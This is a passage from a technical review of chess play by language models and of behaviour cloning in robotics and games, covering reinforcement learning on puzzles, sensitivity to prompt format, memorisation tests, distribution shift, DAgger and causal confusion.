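*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to general-purpose language models that knew little chess. It used two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves.

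When Hwang and colleagues rewarded only the correct move, two of their three models failed to learn. They also tried a graded reward, based on the winning chance that Ruoss and colleagues' engine-trained network gave the chosen move. This usually worked better, but all the models stopped improving at 25 to 30 per cent of test puzzles solved, while a chess model rated 1800 solves 66.5 per cent. First training two of the models on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 did not raise this limit, and the Llama model did worse.

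Hwang and colleagues think the models lacked chess knowledge that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to supply. Given a position and one to five moves, none of the untrained models ever wrote the resulting position correctly. Versions tuned to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52 to 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing when the prompt did not list the legal moves.

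This explanation is consistent with Shen and colleagues' results, but the experiment can't show that the limit is permanent. The models received only 150 updates, enough for one pass through the positions, while Shen and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 to 5,000 updates.

The list of legal moves also contained a hint, because it used PGN notation, which marks checks with "+" and checkmate with "#". In one printed example, the trained 3-billion-parameter model chooses Qg7# from the list after an analysis that puts the black king in the centre of the board, when it is in the corner. Accuracy was much lower with UCI notation, which has no such marks. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less UCI during pretraining. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the marks can give away a good move. If they did, reward may have taught the models to look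 for a "#" in the list, which requires no knowledge of the board.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used UCI for this reason, with the same two Qwen2.5 sizes, and looked for a different obstacle. A model that keeps choosing the same few moves never learns that another one is better. So when none of the model's attempts was the best move, they disallowed the moves it had tried and sampled again. Models trained this way solved more new puzzles than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way. Since the starting models were the same, missing knowledge cannot have been the only limit.

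Teaching a model about chess before reinforcement learning also helps. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved almost no puzzles. They gave Stockfish's solutions to another language model, which wrote explanations as if it were working out the answers itself. After training on about 40,000 puzzles with these explanations, the Qwen3 model found the right first move in 40.9 per cent of 900 test puzzles. Reinforcement learning on other puzzles, with the all-or-nothing reward that had failed with two of Hwang and colleagues' models, raised this to 48.1 per cent.

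Tang and colleagues say the supervised stage was necessary because a model that never solves a puzzle gets no learning signal. That stage also produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning did not help on the 100 hardest puzzles, where the score went from 26 to 22 per cent, a change within the margin of error.

### Which imitators reward can improve

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model's average score before reinforcement learning predicted its score afterwards, as did the share of legal moves among those it mentioned in its reasoning. In their larger runs, the models trained on best moves and on best lines were about equally strong after reinforcement learning, but the best-move model improved less steadily.

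Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, identify a property that skill alone does not capture. The cloned policy has to give some probability to every action the demonstrator might take. They call this demonstrator action coverage and define it by the condition

π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_demo(a | s)

for every state s and action a, where γ is greater than zero. A larger γ means that fewer attempts are needed to find an action the demonstrator would use.

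Ordinary behaviour cloning can fail this condition. In the simplest case, the cloned policy is a table of frequencies, so an action that never appears in the records gets a probability of zero. Suppose strong players choose a certain winning sacrifice 5 per cent of the time in a position that occurs ten times in the data. The chance that none of the ten records contains the sacrifice is 60 per cent. If none does, the clone never plays it, and reinforcement learning that samples from the clone never learns that it wins. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with too few demonstrations, this can leave a clone unable to match its demonstrator however many attempts it makes.

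Their remedy takes into account how uncertain the records leave the demonstrator's behaviour. If a state occurs T times, action a occurs n times in it, and A actions are possible, they estimate the probability of a as

(n + 1) / (T + A).

With 30 legal moves, the unseen sacrifice gets a probability of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Using this estimate alone would make the policy play too many bad moves, so they mix a small share of it into the ordinary clone. The mixture plays more varied moves where data are scarce and stays close to the demonstrator where data are plentiful. They prove that it has the same performance guarantee as the ordinary clone.

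The researchers tested a version of this method for continuous movements on simulated and real robots. To improve each policy, they recorded its successes and failures, trained a network to estimate the value of actions, and used it to choose the best of several actions sampled from the policy. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary clone, before | New method, before | Ordinary clone, after | New method, after |
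|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 63.4 |
| Simulated lifting | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 81.3 |
| Simulated "Square" task | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| Real robot, corn into a pot | 15 | 35 | 25 | 65 |

In the kitchen tasks, two policies that started with almost the same skill differed by 27 points after reinforcement learning. The difference was small in the "Square" task. Each figure for the real robot is based on only 20 test attempts.

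A chess network's output layer gives every move some probability, and the network can generalise from similar positions, so it doesn't fail in exactly this way. But a move with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up in eight attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite research on language models in which a lower prediction loss sometimes went with less improvement afterwards, because the models had become overconfident. Shen and colleagues found the opposite in chess. Their networks saw each game only once, which limits overconfidence, and learned from players of widely varying strength, which may have kept more good moves likely enough to be sampled.

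### Puzzles, games and earlier ability

A chess puzzle has one correct answer, and the player knows there is something to find. Players get no such hint in a real game, so success on puzzles doesn't guarantee good play. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better puzzle results by training on a fixed set of positions, but better moves in full games by training on positions from games against an engine. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that their best model played poorly in full games against o3, and they suspect that its training had too few opening positions.

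Success after reinforcement learning also does not prove that the model had the ability before. As Shen and colleagues note, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Reward can therefore build a policy without imitation, though Shen and colleagues consider this impractical for language models, which have far more possible outputs and would almost never earn a reward at the start.

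A high pass@16 before the reward stage is more direct evidence that the model already had the ability, but it should be compared with the success rate of random guessing. With 30 legal moves at each turn, random play solves a one-move puzzle at least once in sixteen attempts 42 per cent of the time. If the solution requires two correct moves, the rate falls to about 2 per cent.

To measure how much the transcripts contribute, researchers could run the same later stages on an untrained network. The nearest comparison comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained ten networks with 20 million parameters on human games for different lengths of time. These were the only networks whose progress levelled off enough to estimate a limit. The estimated limits on pass@1 ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and were generally higher for networks that had predicted human games better.

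## What general-purpose language models show

The chess networks in the earlier sections learned from game collections that their builders had chosen and counted. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn from huge collections of mostly ordinary text, whose contents their makers seldom disclose. OpenAI did disclose, in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher.

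Game records can only be a small part of such data. After this stage the companies train the models for conversation, and many recent models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Any of these stages may contribute to a good move, and a bad move may come from later training that damaged what the model had learned from game records. These models are therefore weaker evidence than the small networks about what next-token training on transcripts produces. But they make it easy to see how much a model's play depends on how the game is presented.

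### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues the text it receives instead of replying to messages as the company's chat models do. Slatton (2023) had already tested the chat version of GPT-4 at chess. Even with descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, it lost badly to an engine that searched only one half-move deep. He gave the new model a PGN record styled like a grandmaster game and took its continuation as its move. The new model beat a Stockfish level that he rated at 1700, lost to one at 2000, and played at about 1800 by his estimate.

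*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) repeated the comparison over hundreds of games. In the table, a game counts as a loss if the model wrote anything other than a legal move.

| Model | What it received | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal output (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN record to continue | 439 | 16 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | moves as chat messages | 94 | 32 | 1305 |
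| GPT-3.5-turbo | moves as chat messages | 30 | 93 | not rated |

Most of the 16 per cent has little to do with the rules of chess. In 49 of those 70 games the model wrote "1-0", the result of a White win. It was playing Black in 48 of them. Stockfish found a forced mate or a large advantage for White in nearly all these positions, so the model stopped where a human player might resign. Only about 1.4 per cent of the games contained an illegal move by a piece.

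The model could also handle unusual games. Acher began each of 73 games with ten random moves, and the model finished 71 of them without an illegal move. In 61 games against an opponent that moved at random, its only faulty outputs were unfinished pawn promotions and the beginnings of comments.

Other results look more like text continuation. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the model a joke opening, 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, in which White exposes the king for no reason. The model answered with the equally bad 2... Ke7, as people often do when a game isn't serious. In another game, Carlini's colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O". The model continued with "-O", changing the move to queenside castling.

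Carlini also ran a same-position test with Lichess puzzles, giving the model either the real game that led to the puzzle or a legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to the same board. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd history. Carlini suggests that the model may have predicted weak moves because the history resembled a game between weak players, or that the odd moves may have kept it from tracking the board correctly. Both explanations could be true, since Karvonen's skill vector restored only about half of the strength his network lost after random moves.

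### Why the chat models played worse

In 2024 the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish's lowest level, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than any other. Dynomight considered four explanations: that large models can play chess but chat training destroys the ability, that this model had seen more chess games, that its architecture suits chess, or that chess data competes with other kinds of training data. In the forum thread *Rauno's Shortform*, a participant objected that the models without chat training had received instructions instead of a text to continue.

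Dynomight's next experiments weakened the idea that chat training destroys the ability to play. *21st November 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports that adding three examples of correct replies to the prompt improved play enormously. Dynomight also had the model repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own, so that a game record came directly before the new move. The model still had at least part of the skill, but the usual prompts had failed to bring it out.

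Continuing text is not enough to make a model play chess well, however. The older text-davinci-003 also continues text, and it made an illegal move in 72 of the 73 games Acher had it play. The most likely difference is the training data. Willison cites OpenAI's collection of PGN games to explain why no other company's models had shown any skill at chess by then. But OpenAI's disclosure of that collection concerns GPT-4, and outsiders do not know which games GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on.

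Prompt format seems to matter less when a model has little chess skill. Hwang and colleagues, whose models had little chess knowledge before reinforcement learning, got similar results whether the prompt contained a FEN line, a PGN record or both. The effect varies among stronger models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini did 15 per cent better when letters replaced chess symbols in the board diagram, while Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with either.

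### What dependence on format implies

A model that recites memorised games needs the start of a game record to continue from. Recitation would therefore explain why prompting with PGN works and conversation doesn't, but not how the model made only legal moves in 71 of 73 games that began with ten random moves.

Local text patterns would also depend on format. For example, recapturing on the square that follows an "x" depends on how PGN writes captures, so the pattern may not carry over to a conversation. Such patterns could explain much of ordinary play, but they don't explain legal moves against a randomly moving opponent well.

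A model that tracks the board and imitates players could depend on the format just as much. It may have learned to track the board only in lists of moves, because that is where tracking improved its predictions. The format is also evidence of how strong the players are. A record with grandmasters' names in the header makes strong moves likely, whereas a game played through chat messages could easily be between beginners.

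Dependence on format therefore fits all three meanings of "only imitates" and cannot distinguish between them. It does show that the model's policy depends on more than the position, so failure in one format is poor evidence that the model lacks a policy. Lowering only the ratings in the header would be more informative, since a model that imitates players should then play worse. Acher altered the header and found no clear effect, but the new ratings were 2737 and 2612, which don't suggest weak play.

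### Common, near and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from general skill without knowing the training data. They used three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
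- Near positions arise after ten random legal moves by each side and do not occur in the database.
- Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The prompt gave only the FEN line and asked for a move, then a reason of at most three sentences, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had to choose its move before explaining it. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure centipawn loss, capped it at 1,000, and counted every illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

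| Model | Illegal, common (%) | Illegal, near (%) | Illegal, random (%) | Loss, common | Loss, near | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |
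| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |

The GPT rows use moves the models wrote in UCI, and the other two rows use standard notation. Claude's figure for random positions includes 200 answers that hit a length limit because the model began by reasoning in prose. Excluding those answers, 54.3 per cent of its moves there were illegal.

From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss on common positions fell by two thirds, while the loss on random positions hardly changed. When only legal moves were counted, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move on common positions, 292 on near ones and 537 on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with a program that picks a legal move at random. On common positions, GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as this program. On random positions, none of the GPT models without extended reasoning did better than the program,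 even when only their legal moves were counted.

With reasoning at the moderate setting, GPT-5's illegal moves in random positions fell from 65 to 12 per cent. It used about 17,000 tokens per random position, five times as many as per common position. Pleiss and colleagues report that the relative gain per 1,000 tokens was 22.5 per cent on common positions and 3.8 per cent on random ones, which they take as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. But a player who works everything out from the rules would also need more steps in a harder position, so a low gain per token does not show that the model depends on memory.

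### Unfamiliar positions or harder ones

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence of poor generalisation, because the rules are the same on every board. But the random positions are a harder test of the rules, because the player to move is in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 3.4 per cent of the near positions and 0.4 per cent of the common ones. A player who knew how the pieces move but ignored checks would often make illegal moves in the random positions and rarely in the common ones, however familiar the boards were.

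In the random set, positions with a check account for 57 to 97 per cent of a model's illegal moves. They do not explain the whole increase, because GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 32.7 per cent of the near positions without a check and 51.7 per cent of the random ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random positions with a check but in only 0.9 per cent of those without. When it could work through the board in writing, an unfamiliar position alone hardly affected whether its moves were legal.

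The engine Leela gives a rough measure of how hard it is to find good moves in these positions. With two seconds per position, it lost 4 centipawns per move on its best set and 54 on its worst, almost fourteen times as much. The loss on GPT-5's legal moves grew about twentyfold from common to random positions at both reasoning settings. Much of the relative decline therefore also appears in an engine that learned without human games. Leela's losses don't reflect difficulty alone, though, because random boards are probably unfamiliar to it too. GPT-5's loss of 537 centipawns is ten times Leela's 54, but any weak player would lose far more than an engine in hard positions, whether or not the positions were familiar.

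The comparison with random play also has a flaw. The random program moves in all 500 positions, including those with a check, where there are often only a few legal moves and a random choice may well be the best one. The models broke the rules in many of the positions with a check, so their averages for legal moves leave those positions out. The results on random boards show that the models play very poorly there, but not necessarily that they choose moves as randomly as the program does. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a fairer test that uses rare but reachable positions matched for material and number of legal moves.

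The prompt may be part of the problem too. GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in 63 per cent of the common positions, all of them from well-known openings, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely broke a rule when it continued a PGN record. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that a FEN line carries no move history and so cannot bring out a skill that a model has tied to sequences of moves. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of writing the position. For newer models, though, difficulty reading FEN is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the pieces in FEN lines accurately but still played weakly.

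Mészáros and colleagues' small chess network still played mostly legal moves on unfamiliar boards, but its training suited the task much better than that of general-purpose models. It learned from hundreds of millions of FEN lines, each paired with a legal move. General-purpose models have probably seen far fewer such pairs, and much of their chess data lists moves without showing the board. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that these models' tokenizers may also split the FEN line for an unfamiliar board into unusual fragments.

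The tests also differed, because on the strangest boards that Mészáros and colleagues used, Black had only a king. A king cannot give check, so White never had to respond to one, and positions in check accounted for most of the general models' illegal moves. The contrast shows that a transformer can learn rules that hold on strange boards if its training data present them directly, but not whether a general-purpose model could learn them from game records.

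### Playing strength in 2026

In 2025, many general-purpose models still had trouble with an opponent that moved at random. Kolasani and colleagues let models ask for the board and the list of legal moves during a game. At low reasoning settings, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini both scored below 90 per cent against random play, even with the white pieces. When the models could not ask for the legal moves, o4-mini's performance fell by almost 10 per cent and Grok 3 Mini's by almost 30 per cent.

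In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from February 2026 played chess against each other, 40 games per pair. The models received the current position in FEN and the game history in PGN, but no list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it attempted four illegal moves in one turn. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, ahead of o3 (1009), GPT-5.2 (933) and Claude Opus 4.5 (236). Ratings are set so that the weakest model in the tournament has zero, so they are not comparable with human ratings.

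Scales tied to Lichess ratings can give different numbers for the same model. In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, on the scale they used for QUEEN. A public leaderboard tied to Lichess Classical ratings, which includes models released up to November 2026, rates Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly, at 2178, but GPT-5.6 Sol at only 1587. The leaderboard's prompts contain the FEN line, a diagram and the move history, and a model that makes an illegal move gets one more try.

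Gemini 4 Carbon leads that table with 2243, but it has played only 13 games. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra has 1996 after 61 games, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1867 after 11. The best model from the first half of 2025, o3, has 1334, about 900 points behind the leader.

Most of this strength disappears when the models have to move without first reasoning in writing. On the same leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 1866 with medium reasoning and 328 with minimal reasoning. The random player's rating is fixed at 400, and a model can fall below it by forfeiting games through illegal moves. The highest-rated model that does not reason before it moves is still GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, at 1643. The high ratings of 2026 therefore mainly show what models can work out step by step, and provide little evidence about the policy a network learns from game records alone.

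## Behaviour cloning from robot and video-game recordings

Behaviour cloning is much older than language models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it back to 1964. Typically, a person drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Researchers clone people's play in video games in the same way. When the actions are discrete, the training loss is usually the same as in chess, so where cloning works better in chess, the data and the environment should explain why.

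Behaviour cloning has been used in widely varying settings. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained a language model on text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) cloned a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of mining and building. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded people operating a pair of robot arms by remote control.

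| Setting | What the learner receives | Does the history fix the state? | Actions | Timing | Recorded data | Cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess transcripts | the moves | yes | a few dozen legal moves | one per turn | up to about a billion games | a program can reject an illegal move; a blunder can lose the game |
| Text adventures | descriptions and commands | not fully | typed phrases | one per turn | 426 transcripts | an invalid command changes nothing; a bad one can kill the character |
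| NetHack | the game screen | no | discrete commands | one per turn | 55 billion steps | can end the game |
| Minecraft | video | no | key presses and mouse movements | 20 per second | about 70,000 hours | can lose items or kill the character |
| Robot arms | camera images and joint positions | no | continuous joint positions | 30 per second | 3,553 hours | can put the arm or an object somewhere new |

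The robot dataset is small compared with chess datasets. At 30 steps per second, its 3,553 hours come to about 384 million steps, while a billion chess games of about 69 half-moves each contain 180 times as many half-moves as the robot data has steps. Neighbouring robot steps are also nearly identical, so each adds less information than a chess move.

### Robot actions as tokens

Robot models can also represent their actions as tokens. Designers either divide the range of each movement into numbered intervals and give each interval its own token, or compress a short sequence of movements into a few tokens. A language model can then learn to predict these tokens with its ordinary loss. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) cites the example of RT-2, a 2023 model that transfers knowledge from web data to robot control.

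Robot behaviour remains harder to clone than chess play after the change of format. Allshire and colleagues joined a 4-billion-parameter model for images and text to a small network that produces the movements. They tested three ways of connecting the two on throwing bottles into a bin, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright, with 50 trials per task. With one connection, the robot never completed a task. It completed 3.6 per cent of its trials when the large model also learned to predict action tokens, and 32.8 per cent with another connection that used no action tokens.

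Park and Levine made a similar comparison in simulation. Small networks did better when they predicted action tokens than when they produced continuous movements directly, but performance improved with network size with both formats. The token format therefore helps somewhat but does not remove the larger difficulties.

### Distribution shift and the length of the task

A cloned policy learns from states the demonstrator reached but has to act in states it reaches itself, a mismatch called distribution shift. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane produces no examples of steering back from the edge, so a clone that drifts a little may not have learned to return.

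Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how much this can cost. Suppose a clone errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

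With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone would make 0.1 errors per run on average if errors had no effect on later steps. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. About one run in ten has such an error, on average halfway through, so the expected number of errors per run is about 5, and the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the run doubles the expected number of independent errors to 0.2 but raises the bound to 40.

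For chess, Karvonen's larger network supplies a realistic error rate, since 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. If errors are equally likely on every move, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves is

1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.08.

The expected number of illegal attempts is also 0.08, while the worst-case bound is 40² × 0.002 = 3.2.

Two features of chess help keep the total error well below that bound. A program can reject an illegal move and sample another, so the mistake does not change the board. Legal blunders do change it, but ordinary players blunder often, and records of their games contain millions of examples of what people do next. Expert games offer less protection. For example, the Othello network trained on championship games often made an illegal move after a single unexpected move.

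Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the states that the clone reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

If the expert can recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is now the error rate in the states DAgger collects.

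One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Ordinary cloning did not improve as a human driver recorded more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it learned from always jumped well before reaching them, so the data did not show how to get free once the player was right beside one.

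DAgger would be easy to apply in chess, because an engine can supply a good move in any position the model reaches. The counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues propose has the same structure. But training on the engine's moves would shift the model towards the engine's style of play and away from that of the human player it imitates.

### When length stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* contains a more favourable result for training with the negative log probability. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the clone loses at most R × ρ. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to make it small. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state,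 the loss of reward after training on n runs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is again the number of policies the network can express. The length of the run does not appear.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which treats the error rate per step as given. Training on complete runs lowers that rate as the runs get longer. If the clone has a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing with the expert at some point in a run, the chance that it first does so at a given step averages 0.25 per cent in a run of 40 steps and 0.025 per cent in a run of 400.

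The result assumes that the network uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the total reward does not grow with length. Chess meets the last condition because a game has one result however long it lasts. But human players do not always choose the same move in the same position. For such experts, the guaranteed limit on the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

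The experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone did not fall further behind its expert on longer runs. It did fall further behind in a text task, where it had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences seemed to need a more complex network, so the policy got harder to learn. Of these tasks, the bracket task is the most like a chess transcript, because the learner has to track something the text only implies. Walker and Lyons' transformers also lost track of the board more often as games got longer.

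### Continuous actions

A chess model can output exactly the move a person played, but a robot policy can hardly ever match the demonstrator's joint angle exactly. Because it departs slightly from the demonstrator at almost every step, a guarantee that assumes disagreements are rare doesn't apply to it.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks the error of a smooth, deterministic clone grows exponentially with the length of the run, which is much worse than quadratic growth. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. If a deviation grew by 5 per cent per step, for example, one millimetre would become about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

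In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the recordings which pair is real. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, because disturbances die out, but it would imitate either expert poorly. A simple policy that imitates the recordings well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

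More complex policies can avoid this result. Some predict a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before its next observation. Diffusion policies produce an action by gradually removing noise, and can represent several ways of doing a task. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks improved it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states can also prevent the problem. But if disturbances grow by themselves, as when a pole balances on its end, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

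Simchowitz and colleagues give chess moves as an example of the discrete actions that these results don't cover. Writing robot actions as tokens makes the policy's output discrete, but the arm still moves through continuous space, and rounding each movement adds a small error.

### Copying past actions

Giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. If the designers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn to look for pedestrians. Treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

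To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the clone then predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better but scored fewer points. They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity on recorded driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
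|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A clone can predict most actions correctly by repeating the previous one, because the time steps are so short. If a driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds and the computer records 20 actions per second, repeating the last action is correct 99 per cent of the time. The clone is wrong only when the driver presses or releases the brake, which are the moments that matter. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

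De Haan and colleagues solve this by training a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding which subset leads to good behaviour. They run the policies for different subsets and compare their rewards, or ask an expert about states where the policies disagree. They cannot identify the right subset from the recordings alone, because the misleading input predicts the recorded actions well.

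A chess model cannot simply copy a player's last move, because after e2e4, for example, the square e2 is empty. But earlier moves can still mislead the model about what to play. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Karvonen's network both played worse after absurd or random moves, perhaps because such moves suggest weak players. As with the brake light, that evidence would help the model predict a human's next move but hurt its own play. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe has the same source, since the model treats its own action as evidence of what an expert knew.

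### Why choosing one action at a time fails

Researchers had noticed for years that robot policies trained on human demonstrations behave strangely, but collecting real demonstrations is too expensive for controlled experiments. Park and Levine therefore wrote programs that move a simulated arm roughly as a person would. Each demonstration follows a smooth path, but the program varies the strategy, grip and speed between attempts, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. The simulator runs up to 200,000 steps per second, fast enough to keep supplying new demonstrations as a policy trains.

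Even with unlimited data, policies that output one action at a time failed almost completely on two basic tasks, one with a block and one based on the Tower of Hanoi. Policies that output 25 actions at once and carried them all out before taking a new observation succeeded. At 50 actions per second, 25 actions take half a second.

A policy that chooses more often may fail because it has more chances to make an error. Park and Levine tested this explanation with a policy that still chose a new action at every step, but based each choice on a state from up to nine steps earlier. It did well, though not as well as choosing actions in chunks, so frequent choices alone do not explain the failure.

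Another explanation is that people act on plans that the current state does not reveal. Someone reaching around an obstacle decides to go left or right and sticks to it, but a policy that decides afresh 50 times per second can switch sides halfway through. To test this, Park and Levine made the demonstration program choose a new plan at every step, which removed any lasting plan. The gap between single actions and chunks narrowed but did not close, which suggests that accumulating errors and hidden plans both contribute.

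Policies given half a second of recent history often performed worse, although they predicted the demonstrations better. If the missing plan is the problem, the history should help, because the plan is visible in it. Causal confusion could explain the worse performance, as could the larger input, which gives the policy more ways to encounter an unfamiliar situation. Park and Levine leave the question open.

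Chess notation avoids much of this problem because each move is already a chunk. "Nd3" records the player's decision but not the hand movements that carried it out. Chess players also make plans that last several moves, but the model chooses only once per turn, and every move leaves lasting evidence of the plan on the board.

### When overfitting helps

Park and Levine also trained policies on fixed sets of demonstrations. The policies began to overfit, and their loss on new demonstrations rose, but their success rate kept improving. In two tasks, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly better than those trained on 50,000 or 30,000. The difference was statistically reliable, although the demonstrations came from the same source.

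The loss might be a poor measure of these policies. The squared difference between predicted and demonstrated actions tracked success better than the loss did, but it stopped changing while success kept rising, and it did not fully explain the advantage of less data. Limited network capacity does not explain that advantage either, because the advantage remained when Park and Levine used networks four times as large.

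Finally, they suggest that overfitting keeps the policy close to particular recorded movements. Following the most similar demonstration closely may be safer than blending many, since it keeps the arm in familiar states. They did not test this directly. In a related experiment, they changed only the scale of some inputs, which left the training results nearly the same but changed the success rate considerably. Errors in the states the policy itself reached explained the change in success rate better than errors on recorded data.

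Allshire and colleagues saw part of the same pattern on real robots. The loss on new recordings did not reliably predict success, and in one run it rose while performance improved. The training loss and the error in the predicted actions were better predictors.

A chess policy that overfits in this way stays close to its memorised games. Staying close to memorised examples may work for a robot, because a movement that suits one position of a block will nearly suit another a few millimetres away. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn the best move into a blunder, so imitating the most similar recorded game is much riskier. On Razlighi and colleagues' puzzles, copying the answer from the most similar training position worked only a third as often as their trained model.

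### Minecraft and NetHack

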